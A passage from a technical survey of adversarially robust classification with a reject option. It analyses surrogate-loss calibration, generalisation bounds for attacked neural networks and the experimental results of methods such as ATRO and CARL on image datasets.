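$$L(z) = c\,g(z-\beta-\rho) + (1-c)\,g(z-\beta+\rho), \qquad g(a) = \frac{\max\{0,\mu-a\} - \max\{0,-\mu^2-a\}}{\mu}.$$

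The function $g$ equals $1+\mu$ up to $a = -\mu^2$ and then falls in a straight line to 0 at $a = \mu$.

Shah and colleagues conjecture that the double sigmoid is calibrated and support both losses with plots of the conditional risk, but they judge the plots by the faulty condition. For example, with $c = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.54$, the conditional risk of a double ramp with $\mu = 0.55$ and $\beta = 0.3$ has its minimum beyond $\rho+\varepsilon$, which they count as a success. Answering at this $\eta$ has an expected loss of 0.46, while rejecting has a loss of 0.2, so the plot shows that this surrogate is not calibrated.

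Other parameters do work for the double ramp. Each ramp is still at its full height where the target drops exactly when $\beta \ge \varepsilon + \mu^2$, and both steps of the target then stay below the corresponding ramps. Under this condition, $L$ is at least $1+\mu$ times the adversarial reject-option loss at every margin, and its conditional risk is never below $(1+\mu)\min\{\eta, 1-\eta, c\}$.

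The surrogate also has to attain this lower limit. A score of 0 gives $(1+\mu)c$ if $\rho \ge \beta+\mu$, and scores of 1 and −1 give $(1+\mu)(1-\eta)$ and $(1+\mu)\eta$ if $\rho \le 1-\beta-\mu$. So under the conditions

$$\beta \ge \varepsilon+\mu^2, \qquad \beta+\mu \;\le\; \rho \;\le\; 1-\beta-\mu,$$

the excess target risk at any score in $[-1,1]$ is at most $1/(1+\mu)$ times the excess surrogate risk. The double ramp is then uniformly pseudo-calibrated. A suitable $\rho$ exists only if $\beta+\mu \le 1/2$, which neither the plotted double ramp nor the one in the experiments (where $\mu = 0.95$) satisfies.

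With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the values $\mu = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.24$ meet all the conditions. At $c = 0.2$, the surrogate loss is 1.2 for margins up to −0.3, 0.24 between −0.06 and 0.7, and 0 from 0.94. At $\eta = 0.6$, a score of 0 has a surrogate risk of 0.24 and a score of 1 has 0.48, so the minimiser rejects. At $\eta = 0.9$, the risk for a score of 1 falls to 0.12, below the 0.24 for a score of 0, so the minimiser answers.

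This loss is also calibrated at inputs of length 0.94 or more, and minimising it correctly rejects inputs of length up to 0.7. Between these lengths, minimising it can reject inputs that should be answered. At length 0.8 and $\eta = 0.9$, the largest score has a surrogate risk of $0.9\times0.14 + 0.1\times1.2 = 0.246$, above the 0.24 for rejecting, although answering would halve the target risk. With $\beta = \varepsilon+\mu^2$, this range has width $\mu+\mu^2$, so a steeper ramp narrows it. But a steeper ramp is also closer to a pair of jumps, and the gradient is zero on its flat parts, so gradient descent makes no progress there.

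The double sigmoid has no flat parts, but its minimiser may not switch from rejecting to answering exactly at $\eta = 1-c$. With $\mu = 20$, $\beta = 0.25$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $c = 0.2$, the switch is at about 0.797 for inputs of length 1, so the minimiser answers on a narrow range of inputs that it should reject. The extra target risk there is at most about 0.003. Tuning the shift could move the switch to 0.8, but no published proof covers the double sigmoid.

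### The synthetic experiment

Shah and colleagues tested both losses on two-dimensional data that a straight line separates almost perfectly. Each class had 200 training points away from the line and 100 in a strip around it, where they flipped 5% of the labels. They trained a linear classifier on clean data, perturbed some of the points to raise its loss, and then used the shifted loss to train a second classifier on the resulting data. They learned $\rho$ together with the weights, whereas the theory treats $\rho$ as fixed.

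The line mislabels only about 10 of the 600 training points. Even inside the strip, the better label is wrong only 5% of the time, so without an attack Chow's rule rejects nothing at any of the tested rejection costs (0.2, 0.3 and 0.4).

As in ATRO's results, the rows for classifiers that rejected everything show that the reported error includes the cost of rejections. Subtracting that cost and dividing by the acceptance rate gives the error on accepted inputs. The table lists this error for the double sigmoid at $c = 0.2$, with no attack in training or testing.

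| Shift $\beta$ | Reported error | Rejection rate | Cost of rejections | Error on accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.338 | 0.530 | 0.106 | 49% |
| 0.1 | 0.315 | 0.612 | 0.122 | 50% |
| 0.15 | 0.251 | 0.828 | 0.166 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.835 | 0.167 | 50% |

All four classifiers mislabelled about half of the inputs they accepted, no better than guessing. The shift lowered the reported error only by making the classifier reject more often. No classifier in either of the paper's results tables had an error below $c$, with or without an attack, so none did better than rejecting everything.

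One double-ramp classifier rejected 89.5% of inputs on average over ten runs. Its reported accuracy on accepted inputs is 90.4%, but the same calculation gives an error of 48%. This gap would arise if runs that rejected every input were counted as perfectly accurate. Training seems to have failed on an easy problem, so the experiment provides little evidence about the losses.

### The classifier-rejector pair

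These results do not settle whether ATRO's surrogate, the worst-case maximum hinge, is calibrated for a pair $(f, r)$. Shah and colleagues note that Kato and colleagues did not analyse calibration. Cortes and colleagues proved calibration for the maximum hinge, but only for the case without an attacker.

The argument against convex losses does not carry over directly to ATRO, because it relies on the score having to cross the fragile band around $\rho$ to get from rejecting to answering. That holds when the weights have unit norm and the threshold is fixed. ATRO's rejector $r(x) = \langle v, x\rangle$ has a threshold of zero, but the norm of $v$ is not fixed. If an input is farther than $\varepsilon$ from the origin, some direction $u$ makes $\langle u, x'\rangle$ positive at every allowed $x'$. Setting $v = ku$ and raising $k$ from negative to positive then takes the rejector from rejecting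 every allowed perturbation to accepting every one, and the attacker cannot change the decision at any value of $k$.

This removes one obstacle but does not prove calibration. Proving it would require finding the weights that minimise the worst-case surrogate, including its norm terms, at each $\eta$, and then checking that the resulting pair makes the best decision under attack. Even with the constants that give calibration without an attacker, the norm terms could change the value of $\eta$ at which the pair switches from rejecting to answering.

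## Why the bound does not carry over to deep networks

Kato and colleagues acknowledge that they prove no generalisation bound for neural networks. They say this is because nobody can calculate the exact perturbation that maximises a network's loss, and the methods with a theoretical guarantee are impractical. Later work has shown that one can bound the complexity of an attacked network without knowing the worst perturbation. But computing the worst-case loss on the training data is still hard, and the bounds are usually far too large to be useful.

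### The linear proof step by step

A neural network multiplies its input by a weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate, and repeats this over $l$ layers. The most common such function is the ReLU, $\max\{0, z\}$. The table shows which steps of the linear proof still hold when $f$ and $r$ are networks.

| Step for linear models | For networks |
|---|---|
| The truncated surrogate is at least the adversarial reject-option loss | Still true |
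| The standard Rademacher bound applies to the worst-case losses | Still true |
| The dual norm gives the worst case of each hinge term | No such formula |
| The training average is easy to compute | Finding the maximum is NP-hard, and gradient attacks underestimate it |
| The attack lowers every margin by the same amount, $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$ | The amount differs from input to input |
| The attacked class has the ordinary complexity plus one simple term | Needs a different proof |

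A network with one hidden unit illustrates the failures. Let $f(x) = 1 - 4\max\{0, x - 0.5\}$, and take the input $x = 0$ with label +1 and $\varepsilon = 1$. The attacker can reach $x' = 1$, where the score is −1 and the predicted label is wrong. A gradient attack that starts at $x = 0$ never reaches that point, because the gradient at $x = 0$ is zero.

| Method | Lowest margin | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
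| Gradient attack from $x = 0$ | 1 | 0 |
| True worst case, at $x' = 1$ | −1 | 2 |
| Limit from the steepest slope, $1 - 4\varepsilon$ | −3 | 4 |

Starting the attack at a random allowed point would find the error only a quarter of the time. In general, the loss found by a gradient attack is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The generalisation bound has the true worst-case training loss on its right-hand side, so the inequality is no longer guaranteed if the attack's loss replaces it. A network could have an average loss of zero under projected gradient descent and still fail on every training example under a better attack.

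The same function shows why the complexity argument fails. The attack lowers the score by 0 at $x = -1$, by 2 at $x = 0$ and by 4 at $x = 1$. For a linear model the reduction is the same at every input, which kept the attack term small, but here the random signs multiply a different number for each example.

Proofs for networks without an attacker go through the layers in order, treating the outputs of the earlier layers on the training set as fixed and bounding what the next layer can produce from them. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) explains that this approach fails under attack because the worst input depends on all the weights. Changing the last layer changes the perturbation, and therefore the inputs to the first layer.

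### A relaxed loss for one hidden layer

Yin and colleagues avoid the exact worst case by bounding a larger loss that a program can compute. Consider a ReLU network with one hidden layer and a single output. Let $A_i$ be the weights into hidden unit $i$ and $u_i$ the weight from that unit to the output. At any input, some units are active ($s_i = 1$) and the others are not ($s_i = 0$), and the slope of the network is $\sum_i s_i u_i A_i$. A coordinate-wise attack can therefore change the output by at most

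$$\varepsilon\,\max_{s_i\in\{0,1\}}\Bigl\|\sum_i s_i u_i A_i\Bigr\|_1 .$$

With many hidden units there are too many patterns of active units to try them all. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang rewrite the maximum in terms of products of variables that equal ±1, then replace those products with the entries of a positive semidefinite matrix whose diagonal entries are at most 1. Their relaxation is a semidefinite program, which standard software solves in polynomial time, and its value is never below the true maximum.

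The relaxed limit depends on the weights but not on the input, so the attack is again a fixed offset, as it was for linear models, and the complexity argument works. However, the maximum includes patterns of active units that no input near $x$ can produce. This is why the limit on the margin in the example above was −3 when the true value was −1.

For classification into several classes, Yin and colleagues count a training example as safe if its margin, after subtracting the relaxed offset, exceeds a chosen $\gamma > 0$. With high probability, the robust error is at most the share of unsafe training examples, plus the usual last term, plus

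$$\frac1\gamma\left(\frac{4}{n^{3/2}} + \frac{60\log n\,\log(2h)}{n}\,s_1s_2\Bigl[\bigl(\tfrac{b_1}{s_1}\bigr)^{2/3}+\bigl(\tfrac{b_2}{s_2}\bigr)^{2/3}\Bigr]^{3/2}\|X\|_F + \frac{2\varepsilon b_1b_2}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are upper limits on the spectral norms of the two weight matrices, where a matrix's spectral norm is the most it can stretch a vector. The absolute weights in the first layer add up to at most $b_1$, and the lengths of the output units' weight vectors add up to at most $b_2$. $\|X\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared input lengths, and $h$ is the largest of the input dimension, the hidden width and the number of classes. The hidden width appears explicitly only in a logarithm, but $b_1$ usually grows with the width.

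Yin and colleagues report no values of this bound, but a short calculation shows that it is vacuous on MNIST, meaning that it exceeds 1. Suppose all images have the same length $M$. No margin can then exceed $\sqrt2\,s_1s_2M$, so $\gamma$ must be smaller than that for any example to count as safe. Since $b_1\ge s_1$ and $b_2\ge s_2$, the square bracket raised to the power 3/2 is at least $2^{3/2}$. The middle term therefore contributes more than

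$$\frac{120\log n\,\log(2h)}{\sqrt n},$$

which is about 40 for $n = 60{,}000$ and $h = 784$, whatever the weights. It would take about 300 million images to bring this term down to 1.

They also prove that some dependence on the input dimension is unavoidable for networks of any depth. If the product of the spectral norms may be as large as $s$, the complexity of the attacked class is at least a constant times

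$$s\left(\frac{\|X\|_F}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac Dn}\right).$$

In the experiments, penalising the absolute weights of a four-layer network reduced the gap between training and test error on MNIST. The experiments estimated both errors with projected gradient descent, so either may differ from the true robust error. The theorem also covers only networks with one hidden layer.

### Deeper networks

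Early bounds for deeper networks also changed the problem. In *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018), Khim and Loh replace the network with a transformed function whose ordinary risk is at least the network's adversarial risk. *Adversarial Risk Bounds for Neural Networks through Sparsity based Compression* (2019) notes that their bound for two classes does not depend explicitly on dimension if the inputs have bounded Euclidean norm, but that the bound for $K$ classes has an extra factor of $K$.

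*Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) uses the fact that attacking every input amounts to drawing the inputs from a different distribution, and bounds the worst risk over nearby distributions. At $\varepsilon = 0$ this recovers the ordinary bound, but for networks the bound depends explicitly on the input dimension.

Xiao and colleagues, whose paper appeared in a revised version in 2026, bound the complexity of the worst-case loss itself. They compare two networks with losses $h_1$ and $h_2$. Suppose the first has the higher worst-case loss at some training input, and let $x_1$ be the perturbed input that attains it. Then

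$$\max_{x'}h_1(x') - \max_{x'}h_2(x') \;\le\; h_1(x_1) - h_2(x_1),$$

because the second network's worst-case loss is at least its loss at $x_1$. The two worst-case losses therefore differ by no more than the ordinary losses do at a single allowed input. No formula for $x_1$ is necessary. If two networks have nearly equal weights, their outputs are close at every allowed input, so their worst-case losses are close as well. A finite grid of weights can then represent the whole attacked class, and the number of grid points bounds its complexity.

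Let each weight matrix have a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) of at most $M_j$. Let the inputs have size at most $B$ in the attack's norm $\ell_s$, and let the loss have slope at most $L$ in the network's outputs. For an activation such as the ReLU and a network with $N$ weights and no offsets, the complexity is at most

$$\frac{24L}{\sqrt n}\,K\sqrt{N\log(3l)}, \qquad K = \max\bigl\{1, D^{1/2-1/s}\bigr\}\,(B+\varepsilon)\prod_{j=1}^l M_j .$$

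For width $h$, the number of weights is at most $lh^2$, so the bound grows like $h\sqrt{l\log l}$ times the product of the norms. Xiao and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same product of norms but without the factor that depends on width and depth, so this factor may be an artefact of the method.

The final step of the published proof gives a constant of 48, not the printed 24. The printed constant still holds, because the proof also bounds the difference between two losses in the class by twice what is necessary. The comparison above shows that they differ by at most $2LK$. Using this limit in the same integral gives $12LK\sqrt{N(\log(3l)+1)/n}$, which is below the printed bound. This limit also removes the need for the paper's assumption that some network has zero worst-case loss.

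In practice, the bound is far larger than the measured gap between training and test error. Xiao and colleagues trained a VGG-19 image network on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 8/255$. When attacked with projected gradient descent, it misclassified 0.02% of the training images and 58.92% of the test images, a gap of 0.589. The bounds for VGG networks on CIFAR-10 exceeded $10^9$.

Smaller weights cannot repair this. Suppose, as with the hinge loss, that the loss equals 1 when all outputs are zero. The outputs have length at most $K$, so the loss truncated at 1 is at least $1 - LK$ on every training example. The generalisation bound adds twice the complexity, which gives a total of at least

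$$1 - LK + 48LK\sqrt{\frac{N\log(3l)}{n}} .$$

This is 1 or more whenever $n \le 2304\,N\log(3l)$. With two layers, the bound can be informative only if there are more than 4,100 training examples per weight, or about 1,600 with the sharper constant. Even with the sharper constant, the 60,000 images of MNIST would be too few for a network with more than 37 weights.

Xiao and colleagues use the bound to explain why robust generalisation is poor. Across 88 trained networks, adversarial training produced larger weight norms relative to the margin, which fits the larger generalisation gaps. They attribute the rest of the difference to a factor they call inherent to the adversarial setting. This claim is weaker, because even at $\varepsilon = 0$ the factor is $h\sqrt{\log l}$ times the one in the ordinary bound they compare it with. Much of the difference therefore comes from using two different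 proofs. Stronger weight penalties narrowed the gap but also worsened the fit to the training data.

A guarantee relative to the best possible robust classifier is even harder to prove. *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models* (2023) proves one for networks with a limit on their slope. For classification, the bound is $n^{-r} + \varepsilon$ up to constants, with $r > 0$, and the $\varepsilon$ term does not shrink with more data.

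### PAC-Bayes and stability

Two other methods avoid Rademacher complexity. The PAC-Bayes method considers a stochastic network, which draws its weights at random from a distribution $Q$ for each prediction. Before seeing the data, the user fixes a reference distribution $\Pi$. For any loss between 0 and 1, a standard version guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $Q$ at once,

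$$R(Q) \;\le\; R_n(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi) + \log(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\Pi)$ measures how far training has moved the weights away from the reference distribution. It does not depend on the attack, so the last term is the same with or without an attacker. With $n = 60{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a divergence of 1,000 adds 0.09 to the bound and one of 5,000 adds 0.20.

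*Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017) gives PAC-Bayes bounds below 1 for networks with millions of weights, but without an attacker. The Rademacher bounds it reports for ordinary trained networks are vacuous. In *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (2018), Farnia, Zhang and Tse attribute much of the accuracy lost in adversarial training to poor generalisation, and limit the spectral norms of the weight matrices to improve it. Xiao and colleagues class that paper's analysis as an adversarial extension of PAC-Bayes bounds based on those norms.

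*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues, 2024) combines PAC-Bayes with randomised smoothing, which adds noise to the input to limit an attacker's influence. The resulting bounds are informative on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but they apply to stochastic networks and to attacks of limited Euclidean length.

Stability bounds are based on how much the trained network would change if one training example were different. Their size depends on how steep the loss is and on the training procedure, including the step sizes and the number of steps. Xing, Song and Cheng studied the stability of adversarial training in 2021, as did Xiao and co-authors in 2022 and 2024.

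The worst case complicates this approach because it puts kinks in a smooth loss. For the loss $-wx$ with a single weight, the worst case is $-wx + \varepsilon|w|$, which has a kink at $w = 0$. If two training runs have weights just above and just below zero, one gradient step of size $\alpha$ on the same example moves them about $2\alpha\varepsilon$ apart, however many training examples there are. With a smooth convex loss and small steps, such a step would never move them further apart.

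### What a rejector adds

Adding a second output is routine because the argument of Xiao and colleagues already covers several outputs and any loss with bounded slope. One network can produce both $f$ and $r$, and two separate networks of equal depth are the special case where the weights between them are zero. The slope of the maximum hinge is at most $a/\sqrt2$ in its label term and $bc$ in its rejection term. With the calibrated constants at $c = 0.2$, these bounds are 0.71 and 0.33, so $L = 0.71$.

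This gives a bound for deep networks with a reject option. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the adversarial reject-option risk of every such pair is at most

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\min\{\tilde L_i, 1\} + \frac{48L}{\sqrt n}\,K\sqrt{N\log(3l)} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\tilde L_i$ is the true worst-case maximum hinge on example $i$. It is a valid theorem but useless in practice. Nobody can compute $\tilde L_i$ for a large network, and by the calculation above the bound exceeds 1 unless there are thousands of examples per weight.

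Replacing $\tilde L_i$ with a computable upper limit solves the first problem. This requires an upper limit on $r(x') - yf(x')$ for the label term and a lower limit on $r(x')$ for the rejection term, both over the allowed inputs. Both quantities are weighted sums of the network's two outputs, so a method that bounds one output of a network, such as the semidefinite relaxation, can bound them both. As with linear models, bounding the two terms separately adds no further looseness for the maximum hinge but can overstate the plus hinge.

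After training, the same tools can bound the adversarial reject-option loss directly, without a hinge. An accepted error requires $r(x') > 0$ and $yf(x') \le 0$. If for some $\mu$ between 0 and 1

$$\mu\,r(x') - (1-\mu)\,yf(x') < 0 \qquad\text{for every allowed } x',$$

then no accepted error is possible and the loss is at most $c$. If $r(x')$ and $yf(x')$ are both positive for every allowed $x'$, the loss is 0. If neither check succeeds, the only safe value is 1. The label term of the maximum hinge corresponds to $\mu = 1/2$, but after training one can try a different $\mu$ for each input.

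Randomised smoothing gives another upper limit, which does not require analysing the network's layers. Suppose the system adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to each coordinate before applying $f$ and $r$, and the attacker has to choose $x'$ before seeing the noise. On the original input, let $p_A$ be the probability that the system accepts and mislabels, and $p_B$ the probability that it rejects or mislabels. A Euclidean change of length $\varepsilon$ can raise a probability $p$ to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \varepsilon/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The expected loss is $(1-c)p_A + c\,p_B$, so under attack it is at most

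$$(1-c)\,\Phi\Bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) + \frac\varepsilon\sigma\Bigr) + c\,\Phi\Bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \frac\varepsilon\sigma\Bigr).$$

With $c = 0.2$, $\sigma = 0.5$, $\varepsilon = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.01$ and $p_B = 0.10$, the expected loss is 0.028 without an attack and at most 0.071 with one. In practice, one would estimate $p_A$ and $p_B$ by repeatedly sampling the noise, and allow for sampling error. The noise also makes the classifier less accurate, and more noise usually reduces accuracy further.

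Since this limit lies between 0 and 1, the PAC-Bayes bound also applies to it. Stochastic networks are therefore the most promising candidates for an informative training-set bound with a rejector. At $c = 0.2$, with $n$ and $\delta$ as before, the divergence would have to stay below about 4,800 for the bound to guarantee anything better than rejecting every input, even with zero training loss.

### Certificates for one input and bounds on future error

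The limits just described are certificates, each a proof about one input. For a new, unlabelled input, a certificate can show that no allowed perturbation changes the system's decision, but not that the decision is right. For example, a system that gives every input the same label has a perfect certificate for every input. Mustafa and colleagues similarly criticise existing certificates for applying to individual inputs and not capturing generalisation to unseen data.

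A set of labelled examples that played no part in training connects the two. Compute an upper limit $U_i$, between 0 and 1, on the adversarial reject-option loss for each of $m$ such examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true risk of the trained system is at most

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m U_i + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2m}} .$$

With $m = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term is 0.012. Network size does not appear because the test evaluates one trained system, rather than every system that training might have produced. The losses must still be certified upper limits. If they come from a gradient attack, the result bounds future loss only under that attack.

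This is a far better guarantee for a deployed network than the Rademacher bounds above. Those bounds, however, need no separate data and hold for all weights at once, which is useful for understanding why training generalises. Both kinds of guarantee assume that future inputs, before the attacker changes them, come from the same distribution as the sample.

### Guarantees for abstention without a surrogate

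Some theoretical results on abstaining classifiers use no surrogate loss, but they change the problem in other ways. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke et al., 2023) studies a learner that receives inputs one at a time for $T$ rounds. Most inputs come from a fixed distribution, but an adversary may insert any input in any round, however far it lies from real data. The learner predicts or abstains and then sees the correct label.

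The learner incurs a loss of 1 for each wrong prediction and for each abstention on a genuine input. Abstaining on an inserted input incurs no loss. All labels, including those of inserted inputs, must exactly follow some function in a known class.

A threshold on a line shows how abstention helps. Suppose the true label is 1 above an unknown threshold and 0 below it, and the learner knows the distribution of genuine inputs. The labels seen so far confine the threshold to an interval. An input inside that interval divides it in two, and the learner predicts the label that, if correct, would leave the more probable part. Each mistake at least halves the interval's probability, so in a game of $T$ rounds the probability is at most $1/T$ after $\log_2T$ mistakes. From then on, the learner abstains inside the interval and can expect at most one abstention on a genuine input, however many inputs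 the adversary inserts. The expected total loss over a million rounds is at most about 21. If the learner always had to predict, an adversary could force a mistake in every round.

Goel and colleagues extend this to classes of VC dimension $d$, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If the learner knows the distribution of genuine inputs, the total loss is of order $d^2\log T$. If the learner does not know it, they prove a bound of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$ for $d = 1$, and a similar one for axis-aligned rectangles.

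The bound is of little use for deep networks. Their VC dimension $d$ is typically at least the number of weights, according to *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds*. For a network with 100,000 weights, $d^2$ is at least $10^{10}$, so a bound of order $d^2\log T$ exceeds $T$, the largest possible loss, until $T$ reaches hundreds of billions of rounds (ignoring constants).

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, prove a trade-off between performance and robustness. Like Laidlaw and Feizi, they count abstention as an error only on unperturbed inputs. If the classifier's decision boundaries stay fixed, enlarging the region where it abstains therefore raises the nominal error and lowers the adversarial error. Correct answers to unperturbed inputs in the added region become nominal errors, and wrong answers to perturbed inputs there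 stop counting. The changes are strict only if both kinds of input fall in the added region with positive probability, a condition the theorem does not state.

The theorem models the attack only as a new distribution for each class, with no assumption about how the attacker changes inputs. In one dimension, Al Makdah and colleagues also derive a condition for the best abstention region at a given nominal error. Moving any of its edges outwards must reduce the adversarial error by the same amount per unit of added nominal error. Checking this requires knowing each class's distribution before and after the attack. The theorem therefore involves no training sample and gives no result on generalisation.

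The trade-off also depends on counting each abstention as a full error. With a rejection cost of $c = 0.2$, abstaining where both labels are equally likely lowers the expected loss on unperturbed inputs from 0.5 to 0.2. It also removes any accepted errors an attacker could have caused by moving inputs into that region, so both measures improve.

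## Losses used for deep networks and what the experiments show

No published bound is very informative about deep networks with a reject option, so the case for the losses used in practice rests mainly on experiments. Some networks have one output for the label and another for rejection, while other systems reject when predictions disagree. *Learning to Verify* (2026) also distinguishes these two designs. Nearly all the results below come from gradient attacks on small image data sets, so the true worst-case errors may be higher than the measured ones.

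### Squaring the maximum hinge

The main network version of ATRO is based on VGG-16, a standard image network, with outputs $f$ and $r$. Kato and colleagues start from an existing method that trains a network with the squared hinge loss, and replace the hinge with the maximum hinge. The loss on one example is

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\Bigl(\max\Bigl\{0,\ 1+\frac a2\bigl(r(x')-yf(x')\bigr),\ c\bigl(1-b\,r(x')\bigr)\Bigr\}\Bigr)^2 ,$$

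plus a penalty on the weights of the classifier's last layer. Training approximates the maximum over $x'$ with 20 steps of projected gradient descent.

The squared maximum hinge is no longer an upper bound on the reject-option loss. For an input with $r=0$ and a large correct margin, an upper bound must be at least $c$, but the squared loss is $c^2$. At $c=0.3$, the squared loss is 0.09. Replacing $c$ with $\sqrt c$ inside the square would restore the bound.

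Calibration also fails, even without an attacker. Let $q$ be the probability that the likelier label is wrong. For a given $r$, the label terms for the two possible labels always add up to $2+ar$. If neither has to fall below the rejection term, the best $f$ gives the likelier label a term of $q(2+ar)$ and the other $(1-q)(2+ar)$. The expected loss is then

$$q(1-q)(2+ar)^2 .$$

At $r=0$ the rejection term equals $c$, so this formula applies whenever $2q\ge c$. Its value falls as $r$ drops below zero, and the loss is convex, so the best $r$ is negative. The squared loss therefore rejects whenever $q\ge c/2$, for any positive $a$ and $b$, although Chow's rule accepts up to $q=c$. With $c=0.3$ and the constants that calibrate the unsquared loss, the same method gives a rejection threshold of $q=0.07$. This difference from Chow's rule matters less if few images have ambiguous labels, which would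 fit the low rejection rates in the experiments.

### Airplanes against everything else

Kato and colleagues tested binary classification on two image sets, separating airplanes from the other nine classes of CIFAR-10 and zeros from the other digits of SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They set $c=0.3$, trained with perturbations of up to 4/255 and averaged the results of three trials. Their baseline was a network with a reject option but no adversarial training.

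| Attack radius | Method | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 rejected | SVHN error | SVHN rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | 3.8% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| None | ATRO | 4.0% | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 4/255 | Baseline | 26.7% | 4.2% | 11.7% | 1.5% |
| 4/255 | ATRO | 11.3% | 2.6% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| 8/255 | Baseline | 32.7% | 4.1% | 14.6% | 1.6% |
| 8/255 | ATRO | 16.7% | 3.8% | 7.5% | 2.2% |

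ATRO roughly halves the error under attack with almost no loss of performance on clean images. But only 1,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images are airplanes, and Kato and colleagues don't mention subsampling. If they used the full test set, a program that always answers "not airplane" would err on 10% of the images with or without an attack, which is better than ATRO does at both attack radii. On a balanced test set, the same program would err on 50%, and ATRO's 16.7% would be a large improvement. Separate error rates for airplanes and for other images would show whether ATRO can tell them apart under attack.

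The experiment also leaves out a network with adversarial training and no rejector, so it cannot directly show what rejection contributes. The reported precision of rejection allows a rough estimate, if it has its usual meaning of the share of rejected images that the classifier would have mislabelled. Each rejection adds $c=0.3$ to the loss and removes that share on average, so rejection lowers the loss only when the precision is above 30%. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, ATRO's precision was 48.3%. Rejecting 3.8% of the images therefore lowered its loss by $(0.483-0.3)\times3.8$, or about 0.7 percentage points, so nearly all of the 16-point improvement must come from adversarial training. On clean SVHN images the precision was 21.9%, so rejection slightly raised the loss.

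### SelectiveNet under attack

The other version of ATRO attacks SelectiveNet, a network that Geifman and El-Yaniv introduced in 2019. SelectiveNet aims for a chosen coverage, the share of inputs it answers, and has no fixed rejection cost. Its rejector gives each image an acceptance weight $r_i$ between 0 and 1. If $L_i$ is the cross-entropy loss on image $i$, $\bar r$ the average weight and $C$ the target coverage, the main part of the objective is

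$$\frac{\sum_i L_i r_i}{\sum_i r_i} + \lambda\max\{0,\ C-\bar r\}.$$

An auxiliary classifier, used only in training, learns from all the images so that the shared layers do not ignore the rejected ones.

ATRO perturbs the images to increase this whole objective. The derivative of the first term with respect to $r_i$ is $L_i$ minus the term's current value, divided by $\sum_i r_i$. The attacker can therefore increase the term by getting high-loss images accepted and low-loss images rejected, so the attack targets the rejector as well as the classifier. Nobody has proved that minimising the attacked objective minimises the adversarial reject-option loss, and Kato and colleagues acknowledge that this version has no detailed theoretical guarantee.

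At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the reported error fell from 67.7% for plain SelectiveNet to 46.8% for the ATRO version, while the rejection rate fell from 49.3% to 28.3%. These errors make sense as error rates on accepted images. They cannot be the total reject-option loss, because with a rejection cost of 0.3, plain SelectiveNet's loss would be only 65.5% even if it misclassified every image it accepted. The error rates on accepted images give the following shares of all images.

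| | Accepted and wrong | Accepted and right | Rejected | Loss at $c=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelectiveNet | 34.3% | 16.4% | 49.3% | 0.49 |
| ATRO version | 33.6% | 38.1% | 28.3% | 0.42 |

The ATRO version gave about as many wrong answers as plain SelectiveNet and more than twice as many right ones. Both did worse than rejecting everything, which would give a loss of 0.30. On clean images, the ATRO version's error was 8.0%, compared with 3.3% for plain SelectiveNet. The SVHN error at 8/255 fell from 34.5% to 13.3%, but the lower figure varied widely between the three trials (standard deviation 9.1 points).

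### Adding an abstain class

Laidlaw and Feizi use a single softmax classifier with one extra class for abstaining. Their method, CARL, combines the ordinary cross-entropy on the clean image, $-\log p_y(x)$, with $\lambda$ times a surrogate on the perturbed image. (A further term limits how steeply the outputs change with the input.) They compare two surrogates. With $p_y$ for the probability of the true class and $p_a$ for that of the abstain class, both at the perturbed image, these are

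$$\ell^{(1)} = -\log(p_y+p_a), \qquad \ell^{(2)} = (-\log p_y)(-\log p_a).$$

Both losses should be near zero when either the true class or the abstain class is very likely, and should grow without limit as the two classes become unlikely. The sum form $\ell^{(1)}$ does this, but the product form $\ell^{(2)}$ can give a correct prediction about the same loss as an error. If $p_y=0.9$ and $p_a=10^{-6}$, the classifier predicts the right label and $\ell^{(2)}$ is 1.46. If $p_y=p_a=0.3$ and a wrong class has probability 0.4, the classifier accepts the input and mislabels it, and $\ell^{(2)}$ is 1.45.

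The product form has the advantage of being an upper bound on the adversarial error. When the network predicts a wrong class, $\ell^{(2)}$ is at least $(\log 3)^2$, or 1.21. The sum form can be as low as $\log 1.5$, or 0.41, so it is an upper bound only after it is multiplied by about 2.5.

Neither surrogate comes with a proof of calibration, and a two-class calculation shows that CARL with the sum form lacks it. Without an attacker, CARL's target charges 1 for abstaining and $1+\lambda$ for a wrong label, so Chow's rule abstains when $q>1/(1+\lambda)$. Minimising the surrogate over the three class probabilities is a convex problem. Setting the derivatives equal at the point where the abstain class draws level with the likelier label gives the threshold

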